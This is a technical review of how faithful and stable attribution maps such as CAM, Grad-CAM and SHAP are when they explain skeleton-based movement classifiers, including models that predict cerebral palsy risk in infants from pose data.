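Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, applied the faithfulness and stability measures from their action-recognition study to this model. They sampled 160 windows from test infants the model had classified correctly, 24 from infants with cerebral palsy and 136 from infants without. As before, they used 50 random shifts per window and summarised the results as an area under a curve, here for 1 to 19 joints. Each shift was 1% of the infant's height, or about 6 millimetres for an infant measuring 60 centimetres from head to ankle.

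| Ensemble result | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI (change from moving top-ranked joints; higher is better) | 0.782 ± 0.141 | 0.786 ± 0.137 | 0.701 ± 0.130 |
| PGU (change from moving the others; lower is better) | 0.528 ± 0.095 | 0.486 ± 0.103 | 0.695 ± 0.128 |

Dividing by 18 converts these areas to average changes in risk. Moving the top-ranked joints changed the risk by about 4.4 percentage points for both CAM and Grad-CAM, and by 3.9 points for random rankings. Moving the other joints changed it by 2.9 points for CAM, 2.7 for Grad-CAM and 3.9 for random rankings. As with everyday actions, the maps were better at identifying joints that matter little than joints that matter a lot. The random baseline is more convincing here than in the earlier study because its PGI and PGU are almost equal.

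Pellano and colleagues report p-values below 0.005 for both methods against random scores, but these probably overstate the evidence. The published figures fit a test with about 6,000 degrees of freedom. Counting each window separately at all 19 values of k would give 2 × 160 × 19 − 2 = 6,078. The 19 results for each window are far from independent, because each set of top-ranked joints contains the previous one.

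If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, a similar test with one value per window gives CAM a t-statistic of about 0.8 for PGI and 2.1 for PGU. Significance usually requires a value of at least about 2. A paired test, which compares CAM with random scores within each window, would suit the data better and might find a clearer difference.

The choice of infants also limits the result. Pellano and colleagues excluded misclassified infants because, they write, the stability measures require a correct prediction, but the formulas require only that the predicted class stay the same after the shift. The evaluation therefore did not test explanations for the six infants with cerebral palsy whom the model missed or the seven it wrongly flagged, and a doctor would most need a reliable explanation in such cases.

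Both methods were again much more stable than random scores. Relative to shifts in joint position, the CAM maps changed about 27% as much as the random ones. For everyday actions, the figure was 3% to 14% with shifts of 2.5 centimetres. The comparison is rough because the models and skeletons differ, but it gives no reason to think the infant maps are unusually stable.

Grad-CAM was significantly more stable than CAM when stability was measured relative to changes in velocity, and Pellano and colleagues recommend it for finding velocity-related signs of cerebral palsy. The test doesn't support that recommendation, because a constant shift in position cancels out when velocity is calculated, so the measure divides by almost zero. This is why the velocity scores are in the millions while the position scores are about 39.

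### Why the ten designs disagree

Pellano and colleagues also tested one trained network of each design. Grad-CAM beat random scores on both PGI and PGU in nine of the ten networks. CAM had a better PGI than Grad-CAM in eight and a better PGU in nine. The table shows design 1, where the two methods agree closely, and five designs that help explain the differences.

| Design | PGI: CAM | PGI: Grad-CAM | PGI: random | PGU: CAM | PGU: Grad-CAM | PGU: random | Pooling (2022 table) | Pooling (2024 table) |
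|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 0.971 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 1.063 | Global | Global |
| 4 | 1.085 | 0.976 | 0.909 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.885 | Spatial | Spatial |
| 5 | 1.516 | 1.535 | 1.234 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 1.066 | Global | Spatial |
| 7 | 0.711 | 0.739 | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.534 | 0.624 | Spatial | Global |
| 9 | 1.048 | 1.333 | 1.053 | 1.028 | 0.754 | 0.981 | Spatial | Global |
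| 10 | 0.680 | 0.621 | 0.762 | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.588 | Spatial | Spatial |

In design 9, Grad-CAM clearly beat CAM, which did no better than random scores. In design 10, random scores had a higher PGI than either method, although only the lead over Grad-CAM was significant in the paper's tests. The random scores may have done well by chance in design 10, since their PGI was well above their PGU. *Opening the Black Box*, a thesis that covers this evaluation, describes both methods as beating random scores on all metrics, which is true of the ensemble but not of design 10.

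The architecture table in the 2024 paper doesn't fit the idea that pooling explains where CAM and Grad-CAM differ. The two methods must agree when a linear head follows global pooling, yet the table lists global pooling for designs 7 and 9, where they differ, and spatial pooling for design 5, where they agree.

The table Groos and colleagues published in 2022 fits much better. It lists spatial pooling for designs 4, 7, 9 and 10, the four designs in which the methods diverge. It may also be more reliable, because the later table gives designs 1 and 3 three levels in their main branch, while the original search allowed only one or two.

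Even if the 2022 table is right, pooling explains only why the maps differ, not which one is better. Among those four designs, Grad-CAM did better in designs 7 and 9, and CAM did better in 4 and 10. Only one trained network per design was tested, so chance differences in training could also explain part of the pattern. Testing all seven networks of each design would show how much.

### Changing how fast and how far the joints move

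A constant shift reveals little about movement, which is what clinicians look at. In *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (2025), the same research group changed the movement itself. They used 493 test windows that at least three quarters of the networks scored above the risk threshold, and 493 that at least three quarters scored below it.

The researchers first used the training data to choose which joints to change. In high-risk windows, a joint counted as "red" if at least three quarters of the networks gave it a score above a cut-off, which was about 0.29 for CAM and 0.17 for Grad-CAM. They ranked the joints by how often they were red. Two automatic rules then split the ranking into important and unimportant joints, called "marked" and "unmarked" below. A joint counted as important only if both rules classed it that way.

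In low-risk windows, the researchers ranked joints by how often they were "green", meaning that at least three quarters of the networks scored them below the cut-off. "Important" therefore meant a low score in low-risk windows but a high score in the other group. If the software set negative scores to zero, a green joint may have counted strongly against cerebral palsy or played no part in the prediction.

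To change velocity, the researchers kept each joint's path but changed its speed along that path. They chose the speed change by comparing speeds in the window with typical speeds in its risk group. For example, if a wrist's 95th-percentile speed was 2 units in one window and 3 in the training data, the base factor was 3/2 = 1.5. They multiplied this factor by one to five, so the wrist moved 1.5 to 7.5 times as fast as before. Joints in the same body segment changed together, which helped keep limb lengths realistic.

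To change angles, they multiplied each joint's frame-to-frame rotation while preserving bone length, which widened or narrowed the range of movement. The table gives the approximate median risk after the velocity changes. Before those changes, the median was 0.02 in low-risk windows and 0.89 in high-risk windows.

| Windows and method | Joints changed | Slowed down | Sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, CAM | Marked: arms, right leg | 0.20 | 0.01–0.02 |
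| Low risk, CAM | Unmarked | 0.05 | – |
| Low risk, Grad-CAM | Marked: right leg, right hip | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Low risk, Grad-CAM | Unmarked | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| High risk, CAM | Marked: head | Little change | Little change |
| High risk, CAM | Unmarked | Above 0.92 | 0.36–0.15 |
| High risk, Grad-CAM | Marked: head, neck, shoulders | Little change | Little change |
| High risk, Grad-CAM | Unmarked | 0.93 | Below 0.20 |

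In high-risk windows, both methods marked the head region, though with slightly different sets of joints. Changing the head region's speed hardly affected the predicted risk. Speeding up the joints that CAM had not marked cut the median predicted risk from about 0.89 to between 0.36 and 0.15, and the stronger settings would reverse the classification.

Changing the angles had smaller effects but followed the same pattern. Widening the movement of the unmarked joints in high-risk windows lowered the median risk to about 0.5, while changing the marked joints left it between 0.89 and 0.90 under CAM's grouping.

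CAM did better in low-risk windows. Slowing its marked joints raised the predicted risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing the larger set of unmarked joints raised it only to 0.05. The paper describes the effects as generally much larger in high-risk windows, but this is partly because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near zero. The rise from 0.02 to 0.20 is 2.5 in log-odds, close to the 2.7 for the fall from 0.89 to 0.36.

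### Why changing the head had so little effect

The high-risk result may be a failure of both methods. The marks could be unfaithful because both classes share weights, or because of how the researchers selected the joints. The "red" rule could also explain the result, because it measures agreement between networks more than the size of a contribution. Under CAM, a joint that scores 0.30 in all 70 networks is red, but one that scores 0.9 in 50 networks and 0.1 in the other 20 is not, although its average is more than twice as high. If the networks all used the head slightly but relied heavily on different limbs, the head would be marked and the limbs would not.

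Alternatively, the head may matter in a way that the changes did not affect. Changing the speed of a movement does not change its path, so an infant whose head stays turned to one side would still have it turned to that side. A head that barely moves would also stay nearly still at five times its speed. The researchers suggest that their changes may not capture the complexity of head movement, or that the model is biased towards the limbs.

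The comparison was also uneven because the head segment has five joints, which leaves 14 in CAM's unmarked set, including all four limbs. Changing 14 joints would probably have more effect than changing five, even if the map had ranked the joints perfectly. The 2024 evaluation compared each set with random sets of the same size, but the 2025 study did not. The 2025 study also applied one fixed list of joints to every window in a risk group, so it tested a summary of many maps. If the map for one window highlighted a baby's left arm, that would not have affected which joints the researchers changed in that window.

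Finally, the evidence in the head's cells may have come from the limbs. Several of the ten designs use graph convolutions that reach joints up to four links away in a single layer, roughly the distance from a wrist to the head. After a few layers, a score at the nose could reflect the movement of both arms. In that case, speeding up the arms would lower the predicted risk and changing the head's movement would have no effect, even if the map accounted exactly for what the last layer computed.

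*The 5000 Babies Project*, a feasibility study with a different model, makes this more plausible. Its best predictors were raw positions and features that relate one joint to another, while tracks of single joints were less effective. If the useful information lies in how joints move together, a map that colours each joint separately cannot locate it precisely.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

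Replacing a body part's movement would test these explanations more directly than changing its speed. A researcher could take a high-risk window and replace the head's movement with that of a low-risk infant, scaled to fit and attached at the upper chest. This would change the head's posture, speed and range together. A second version would use the low-risk infant's limb movement and keep the original head movement. After each replacement, the researcher would record the predicted risk in log-odds and recompute a signed difference map for every network.

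| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Replacing the head lowers the risk substantially | The speed and angle changes missed what matters about the head |
| Replacing the head does little; replacing the limbs lowers the risk and the head's scores | Information from the limbs had spread to the head's cells |
| Replacing the head does little; replacing the limbs lowers the risk, but the head's scores stay high | The marks on the head are unfaithful |
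| Replacing five limb joints has no more effect than replacing the head | The size of the unmarked set caused much of the original difference |

A mismatch where two infants' movements are joined could affect the networks' predictions. Replacing body parts with those of another high-risk infant would control for this, because the predicted risk should stay high. If it fell, the networks would be responding to the mismatch. The experiment should also repeat the original marking procedure with difference maps. If the head was no longer marked, the shared weights or the removal of negative scores would be the likely cause of its original marking.

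### Why limb speed is not yet a clinical marker

Slower movement of the arms, hips and legs raised the model's predicted risk, and faster movement lowered it, whichever method had chosen the joints. This was the most consistent finding, and it doesn't depend on the maps. But it describes how 70 networks behave, which isn't enough to establish a clinical marker in infants. The researchers say that their findings need prospective clinical validation.

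The researchers sorted the windows by the model's predictions, not by diagnosis, so the high-risk group can include infants who never developed cerebral palsy. A feature that changes the prediction in those infants' windows may be contributing to the model's error.

Four test infants had exaggerated fidgety movements, which are excessively large and fast. The GMA does not try to predict outcomes for infants with these movements. The model classified all four as healthy, including one who had cerebral palsy. Although a single case proves little, a model that treats fast movement as a sign of health would be likely to make this error.

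The networks may also have learned differences between groups of infants. In the training data, 35.7% of the infants from a Belgian study of stroke had cerebral palsy, compared with 19.4% of those from an Indian study of newborn brain dysfunction and 12.5% of the rest. If the Belgian infants moved more slowly on average for an unrelated reason, such as their age when filmed, a network could gain accuracy by linking slowness to cerebral palsy. The test set has a similar mix of infants, so the same shortcut would improve accuracy there too.

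To establish limb speed as a marker, researchers would have to measure it in new infants, follow them until diagnosis, and show that it adds to what the GMA already detects. Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) provide a possible starting point in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*. They calculated 38 movement features, including velocities, for infants at a hospital in Philadelphia and released the feature data. Their model predicted clinicians' GMA scores with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on 186 infants set aside before they developed it.

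Other researchers could use these features to check whether slow limbs accompany absent fidgety movements at a hospital that was not involved in training the 70 networks. The data could not show whether slow limbs predict cerebral palsy, because the scores record a clinician's judgement at about three months, not the later diagnosis. Outside groups also cannot easily repeat the tests of the maps because, as Segado and colleagues point out, the full 2022 model is not publicly available.

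## How the results compare with other attribution methods

CAM and Grad-CAM score cells inside the network, where values from neighbouring joints have already mixed. Several other attribution methods score the coordinates that enter the network, so their scores don't need to be mapped back to the body. Most of these methods do need a baseline, a set of values that stands for the absence of information. For a photograph, the baseline can be a grey or blurred patch. A pose sequence has no equally natural baseline, because every joint always has a position.

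### How the alternatives work on a pose sequence

An input gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as one coordinate changes. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the whole network and needs no baseline. Integrated Gradients converts these rates into shares of the logit. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, give a formula that amounts to

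score of x = (x − x₀) · (average gradient for x on the path from baseline to clip)

where x is one coordinate and x₀ is its baseline value. Software moves the whole clip in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to its real values, computing the gradients at each step. The scores add up to the clip's logit minus the baseline's logit.

The drinking example shows how much the baseline matters. The rising-wrist filter adds 1.2 to the logit. This is the sum of the wrist's heights in the last two frames minus the sum in the first two (1.5 + 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.9). The table gives the scores for this filter alone.

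| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist height (metres) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 1.2 |
| Input gradient | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 m | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0.9 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
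| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1.2 m | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

All three Integrated Gradients maps are correct for their baselines. With the floor as the baseline, the first two frames count against drinking. With the starting height, they have no effect, and with the clip's mean height, they support drinking as much as the last two frames do. Grad-CAM peaks at frame 4, where every input-based score is zero, because it scores a filter output that compares frames 3 and 5.

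With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also multiplies each gradient by the coordinate itself, which favours large values. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on electrocardiograms. They trained four networks to detect heart conditions, then compared the maps from 13 gradient-based methods with the parts of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines recommend inspecting. The average rank correlation between Integrated Gradients scores and the size of the signal was 0.69. For two conditions that show in a low-amplitude part of the heartbeat, Integrated Gradients put less of its score in the recommended part than random scores did.

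This tests plausibility, since the networks may not have used the recommended parts. With skeletons, the same multiplication of gradient by input gives an ankle coordinate 90 centimetres from the pelvis nine times the score of a hip coordinate 10 centimetres from it when their gradients are equal.

Occlusion replaces part of the clip and records the change in the output. Hiding each joint of a Kinect skeleton in turn takes 25 extra runs, or 7,500 if each joint is hidden separately in each of 300 frames. The result depends on the replacement value. In the drinking example, setting the wrist's height to zero in frame 4 makes the wrist appear to drop to the floor and shoot back up. The filter's output becomes 0 at frame 3 (after the ReLU) and 1.5 at frame 5, so its contribution to the drinking logit rises from 1.2 to 2.1. Using the clip's mean height of 1.2 metres instead changes nothing, because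 the wrist is already at that height in frame 4.

Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. In the earlier clapping example, the probability was 0.9 with at least one wrist intact and 0.3 with neither, so hiding one wrist has no effect and both wrists score zero. SHAP instead averages each joint's effect over every possible order of restoring the joints one at a time. Restoring the first wrist raises the probability by 0.6 and restoring the second adds nothing, so each wrist averages 0.3.

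An exact SHAP calculation for 25 joints requires testing about 34 million combinations of joints, so researchers use approximations. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, a 2026 reproducibility study, describes two methods that these approximations build on, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT. Kernel SHAP tests a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear model to the results. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. DeepLIFT takes much less computation, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of background clips.

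Grouping frames into segments also saves time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that the number of segments affected explanation quality more than the method of choosing segment boundaries. Dividing the series into equal-length segments worked better than most of the specialised algorithms. Ten segments per joint would reduce a 300-frame Kinect clip from 7,500 units to 250.

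Occlusion and SHAP can also explain classifiers that have no usable gradients. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) used sampled Shapley values and feature ablation, a form of occlusion, for this reason. Both methods used a background set to simulate missing values.

Graph explainers score the structure of the graph. In *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort them into several families. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn which links matter most to the prediction. GNN-LRP scores walks along the links, and GraphLIME fits a simpler model to explain the features at each node. For a skeleton, a walk from hand to wrist to elbow could show how evidence reached the elbow's cell, which CAM cannot show. A single important link is less informative, because every clip has the same skeleton and the link doesn't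 identify a movement. Liu and colleagues note that these methods were designed for static graphs and do not capture how a graph's history affects a prediction.

| Method | Unit scored | Baseline | Passes through the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Cells of the last feature maps | None | 1 forward | Needs a pooled linear head; cells mix joints |
| Grad-CAM | Cells of a chosen layer | None | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Averaging can credit unused cells; maps depend on the layer |
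| Input gradient | Coordinates | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | Describes only very small changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Coordinates | One reference clip | 1 forward and 1 backward per step, often 50 steps or more | The baseline can change the map |
| Occlusion | Any group of coordinates | Replacement values | 1 forward per group, plus the original | Can miss redundant evidence |
| SHAP | Coordinates or groups | A set of background clips | A few per background clip for Deep SHAP; often thousands for Kernel SHAP | Common versions treat linked joints as independent |
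| Graph explainers | Links, walks or nodes | Usually none | Many if the method fits a mask to each clip | A link is not a movement |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores for a single logit are as ambiguous as CAM's, and using the log-odds solves the problem for them too.

In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), switching from occlusion to HiResCAM reduced the time needed to compute maps for 87 microscope slides of prostate tissue from 3.3 days to 2 hours. HiResCAM also did better on the study's measures of map quality.

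### SHAP and Grad-CAM on the same skeletons

Tempel and colleagues made the most direct comparison on pose data, in a study posted in December 2024 and published in *Applied Intelligence* in November 2025. They used two graph networks, one for NTU RGB+D 60 and one for the infant videos. Each network has four input branches, for positions, velocities, bones and accelerations, which merge into a main branch. They used Deep SHAP to score the inputs to all four branches against 100 background clips. They applied Grad-CAM to the main branch, either after its temporal convolution or after the attention layer that follows.

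SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked the joints differently. In one part of a clip of someone picking something up, SHAP gave high scores to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM highlighted the left arm and leg. The methods agreed more for one infant with cerebral palsy, where SHAP and Grad-CAM after the attention layer both ranked the knees highest. Grad-CAM after the temporal convolution ranked the same infant's joints differently, so the choice of layer mattered as well as the choice of method.

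Tempel and colleagues also found that SHAP scores varied less between clips, which they interpret as greater certainty about the ranking. Low variation does not establish certainty, because a map that did not depend on the clip would not vary at all.

#### Changing the learned links

Tempel and colleagues tested the rankings by changing the network instead of the clips. The network's graph layers learn a weight for each link between joints, and the test altered these weights for up to ten joints, in the order each method ranked them. On NTU RGB+D 60, the SHAP and Grad-CAM rankings both reduced accuracy more than random rankings did. For the first few joints, SHAP's ranking reduced it at least as much as Grad-CAM's. The effect of SHAP's ranking then levelled off, after about six joints for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe, and Grad-CAM's ranking caused the larger overall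 drop in all three classes tested.

For unimportant joints, SHAP did better than Grad-CAM on the "picking something up" class and slightly worse on the other two. This comparison is hard to interpret because Tempel and colleagues chose Grad-CAM's unimportant joints using negated gradients, which pick out joints that count against the class rather than joints that don't matter.

Tempel and colleagues warn that the test may favour Grad-CAM because of its focus on spatial structure. The earlier two-layer graph example shows how this could happen. Its only nonzero input was at the hand, but the CAM scores were 1 for the hand, 2 for the wrist and 1 for the elbow. Cutting either all the wrist's links or the hand's only link reduces the total from 4 to 1. The test therefore gives the two joints equal importance and does not penalise the map for ranking the wrist first. Changing the coordinates would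 reveal the difference, because setting the hand's input to zero removes the whole score, while the wrist's own input contributes nothing.

Grad-CAM's better result is evidence that it finds joints where the network's links matter, but it is weaker evidence that it finds the body part whose movement produced the prediction. Repeating the test with realistic changes to the coordinates would show whether Grad-CAM still does better.

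#### When an attention layer selects frames

On the infant videos, the area under the ROC curve fell sharply when the test changed the joints ranked highest by Grad-CAM applied after the temporal convolution, particularly once four joints had been changed. It fell more steadily with SHAP's ranking. With Grad-CAM applied after the attention layer, performance rose and fell erratically as the test changed more joints.

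Tempel and colleagues attribute this to the layer's function. In the infant network, the layer gives weights to frames and activates all the joints in an important frame together. In the NTU RGB+D network, the corresponding layer gives weights to joints, and its maps produced a smooth decline.

A frame weight that multiplies all joints equally preserves their order within the frame but can change their order after averaging over time. Suppose the wrist scores 4 and the hip 1 in one frame, and the wrist scores 1 and the hip 2 in the next. The unweighted averages are 2.5 for the wrist and 1.5 for the hip. With attention weights of 0.1 and 1.9, they become 1.15 and 1.95, so the hip now ranks first. The weighted map may correctly show which moment the network emphasised, but a test that alters joints throughout the clip cannot confirm this.

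#### Layers that do not agree

Tempel and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps from the input branches with the map from the main attention layer. They tested three stages of each branch, separately and in combination. The rank correlations between the branch maps and the attention-layer map ranged from −0.14 to 0.08 on NTU RGB+D 60 and from −0.14 to 0.16 on the infant videos. They conclude that SHAP is better for dividing a prediction among positions, velocities, bones and accelerations.

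SHAP suits that purpose better because it scores those inputs directly. But the correlations show only that early Grad-CAM maps differ from late ones, not that SHAP's scores are right. For the infant network, the reference map also came from the frame-attention layer that performed poorly in the test of joint rankings.

Dividing a prediction among the four inputs is also difficult because the software calculates them all from the same joint positions. SHAP can replace a wrist's velocity while keeping its position, but no real wrist can move that way. Tempel and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's assumption of independence may dilute the scores of connected joints. The assumption may also dilute the scores of connected inputs.

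#### Runtime and what it buys

| Dataset | Grad-CAM, one layer | SHAP, 20 background clips |
|---|---|---|
| Infant videos | 0.35 hours | 3.25 hours |
| NTU RGB+D 60, one class | 0.06 hours | 3.22 hours |

SHAP took about 9 times as long as Grad-CAM on the infant videos and 54 times as long on NTU RGB+D 60. These figures understate the difference because they cover one SHAP run, and memory limits made five runs necessary to use all 100 background clips. If each run took the same time, the full calculation would take about 16 hours per dataset. However, SHAP scores all four inputs, while the Grad-CAM time covers one layer.

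Tempel and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for quick spatial feedback and SHAP for detailed offline analysis, describing Grad-CAM as showing "where" and SHAP as showing "why". The recommendation is sensible, but a SHAP score gives a coordinate's share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the background clips, which doesn't explain why a movement matters. An infant's scores would also mean something different if the background included only healthy infants than if it also included infants with cerebral palsy.

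They also consider SHAP theoretically sounder because Shapley values satisfy several axioms, including that the scores add up to the prediction. But CAM scores also account exactly for the logit when the head is suitable, and the axioms apply to exact Shapley values, which Deep SHAP only approximates.

### Does smoothing make an explanation more faithful?

Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, compared Grad-CAM with SHAP and with T-SHAP, a smoothed version that averages each SHAP score over five neighbouring frames. Their classifier, an LSTM, separates falls from three other classes in NTU RGB+D with 94.3% accuracy. To test faithfulness, they set the highest-ranked inputs to zero in stages and summarised the classifier's loss of confidence in a single score, where higher is better. T-SHAP scored 0.91, SHAP 0.89 and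 Grad-CAM 0.82.

The comparison with Grad-CAM may not be fair. The paper states that all the methods explained the same predictions, but it also describes running Grad-CAM on a separate convolutional network. In another of its tables, SHAP scored only 0.80 on a one-dimensional convolutional network. If that was the network used for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM slightly outperformed SHAP on the same model. A network that convolves only over time would also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because the map would give every joint in a frame the same score, while the test ranks each joint in each frame separately.

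Smoothing could improve faithfulness if SHAP's errors vary randomly from frame to frame. Averaging five independent errors with equal variance reduces that variance to a fifth, and a fall lasts long enough for its important frames to be next to each other. But if the prediction depends on a single frame with a score of 0.5, T-SHAP gives 0.1 to that frame and to each of the four irrelevant frames around it.

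The results for different smoothing windows do not show which effect dominates. Averaging over three frames scored 0.85, five frames 0.91, and seven frames 0.93. The lightest smoothing did worse than no smoothing (0.89), which is odd if smoothing steadily removes errors. Differences in the test runs may explain the dip, and could also explain a gain as small as 0.02.

Smoothing also changes which frames the test removes. Without smoothing, the test may remove isolated frames and leave enough of the movement on either side for the LSTM to recognise. With smoothing, it tends to remove a continuous stretch, so confidence could fall further just because the gaps are longer. A useful control would be to smooth random scores over the same five frames. If their faithfulness score also rose, the longer gaps would explain part of the improvement.

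Saleh and Tabatabaei rate T-SHAP's stability over time as high, SHAP's as medium and Grad-CAM's as low to medium. They measure stability by the average squared change between consecutive frames, which a moving average is designed to reduce. These ratings support the claim that T-SHAP is easier to read, but they don't test whether the scores match the model.

The study shows that SHAP need not be slow. On this small LSTM, an explanation took 12 to 20 milliseconds, and smoothing added about 0.7 milliseconds. Running time depends on the size of the model and the type of approximation, so not every pose classifier will take the hours that Tempel and colleagues needed.

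### Why three methods ranked the torso differently

In *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi (2026) used clips of 97 performers expressing 12 emotions, so chance accuracy is about 8.3%. They examined body regions in three ways. First, they trained a new temporal convolutional network on each region alone. Second, they set one region's inputs to zero in a network trained on the whole body. Third, they measured input gradients in a separate graph network, averaging over the joints in each region so that larger regions had no advantage.

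| Region | Accuracy when trained on this region alone | Accuracy with this region set to zero | Share of input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and hands | 20.6% | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| Legs | 19.2% | 9.4% | 22.2% |
| Torso | 17.4% | 8.3% | 47.8% |

The whole-body network scored 24.9% in the training experiment and 27.1% in the occlusion experiment, because the two experiments used separate runs. The torso was the least useful region on its own but had by far the largest gradient. The arms showed the reverse pattern. Occlusion reduced accuracy almost to chance whichever region was hidden, so it gave no clear ranking.

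A small example shows how all these results can hold for one task. Suppose a model measures the heights of four arm joints relative to one trunk joint and adds up the differences. The trunk is always at 1.0 metres. The arm joints are at 1.4 metres in angry clips and 1.0 metres in sad ones, so the sums are 1.6 and 0. The model predicts anger when the sum is above 0.8.

A new model trained on the arms alone can separate the emotions perfectly, while one trained on the trunk alone performs at chance. The original model's gradient has a magnitude of 1 for each arm joint and 4 for the trunk, because the trunk appears in all four differences. Averaging within regions gives the trunk 80% of the total. Setting the trunk to zero raises the sums to 5.6 and 4.0, so the model predicts anger for every clip. Setting the arms to zero makes the sum −4 for every clip, so the model always predicts sadness.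 If the two emotions are equally common, accuracy falls to 50% in both cases.

These results are all valid because each method measures something different. Training on one region measures how much information it contains, occlusion measures how a trained model responds when the region's values change drastically, and gradients measure how it responds to tiny changes. Arzate Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that the graph network may use the torso as a frame of reference for the limbs.

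Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation because the gradients came from a different network, and the graph network may use the torso more than the temporal network does. Computing gradients for both networks would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The graph network ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, so CAM could add a fourth ranking, based on each cell's contribution to the logit.

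A more specific problem with the occlusion result is that the test zeroes the six numbers describing each joint's rotation, and six zeros do not represent any rotation. Arzate Cruz and colleagues treat the test only as a diagnostic for this kind of reason. Replacing a region with rotations from another clip would at least keep each joint's input valid.

A single ranking of body regions would also hide differences between emotions. Networks trained on the arms were relatively good at recognising anger and fear, while those trained on the legs retained useful information about shame. The torso was less useful overall but still helped networks recognise sadness and gratitude.

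### Benchmarks with known answers

Artificial data can show whether a method finds the right part of the input, because researchers choose where to put the informative signal. Ismail and colleagues built 70 such datasets, each with 50 features over 50 time steps, and tested ten attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the features within them. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and many maps were no better than random ones.

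An attribution method that scores every coordinate in a pose sequence may still identify only the right moment, without distinguishing the wrist from the knee.

Ismail and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy after their highlighted values were removed had the lowest precision and recall. A steep fall therefore did not mean that a method had found the informative values. Their remedy masks each time step and measures how much the map changes, then does the same for the features within the important steps. On one dataset, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for input gradients from 0.331 to 0.399, but it required much more computation.

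A newer benchmark in *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM with other attribution methods on four artificial datasets and three real ones. For the artificial data, the table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. For the real data, it shows average accuracy after retraining the classifier on only the highest-ranked time points, with the share kept rising in steps to 100%.

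| Dataset | Random | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Animal sounds | 67.9% | 69.8% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| Brain recordings during sleep | 62.7% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 66.9% | 80.4% |
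| Machine faults | 73.9% | 81.4% | 93.7% | 67.8% | 93.1% |

None of the four methods beat the other three on every dataset. Integrated Gradients did much better than Grad-CAM on the brain and machine recordings but worse than random scores on animal sounds. Grad-CAM was the only one of the four to beat random scores on every dataset, although the introduction to *TimeSliver* describes it as poor at finding important times. Pandey and colleagues' own method scored highest on all seven datasets, but it builds the attribution into a new classifier, so it cannot explain an existing one.

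The benchmark suits Grad-CAM because it scores only time points, not whether a method can identify the right joint or coordinate. The real-data tests retrain networks, so a high score shows that the selected time points contain enough information for new networks to learn the task, but the original network may have relied on other time points. Training on one body region likewise shows that the region contains enough information to learn the task.

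The choice of perturbation can also affect such comparisons. *GRAIL* (2026) therefore evaluates each method once with neutral replacement values and once with generated values that resemble real data. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines whether a perturbation affects every class in the same way. For a skeleton, setting a wrist's velocity to zero removes evidence of waving but may add evidence of standing still. Reporting results for each class would prevent good results on one action from hiding a problem with another.

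### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Which cells contributed to this logit? | CAM with a pooled linear head; HiResCAM with one dense layer | Compare the sum or mean of the scores with the logit |
| Why did the model choose this action over the runner-up? | A difference map, or another method applied to the log-odds | Repeat with other likely classes |
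| Which coordinates separate this clip from a typical one? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients | Change the baseline or background clips |
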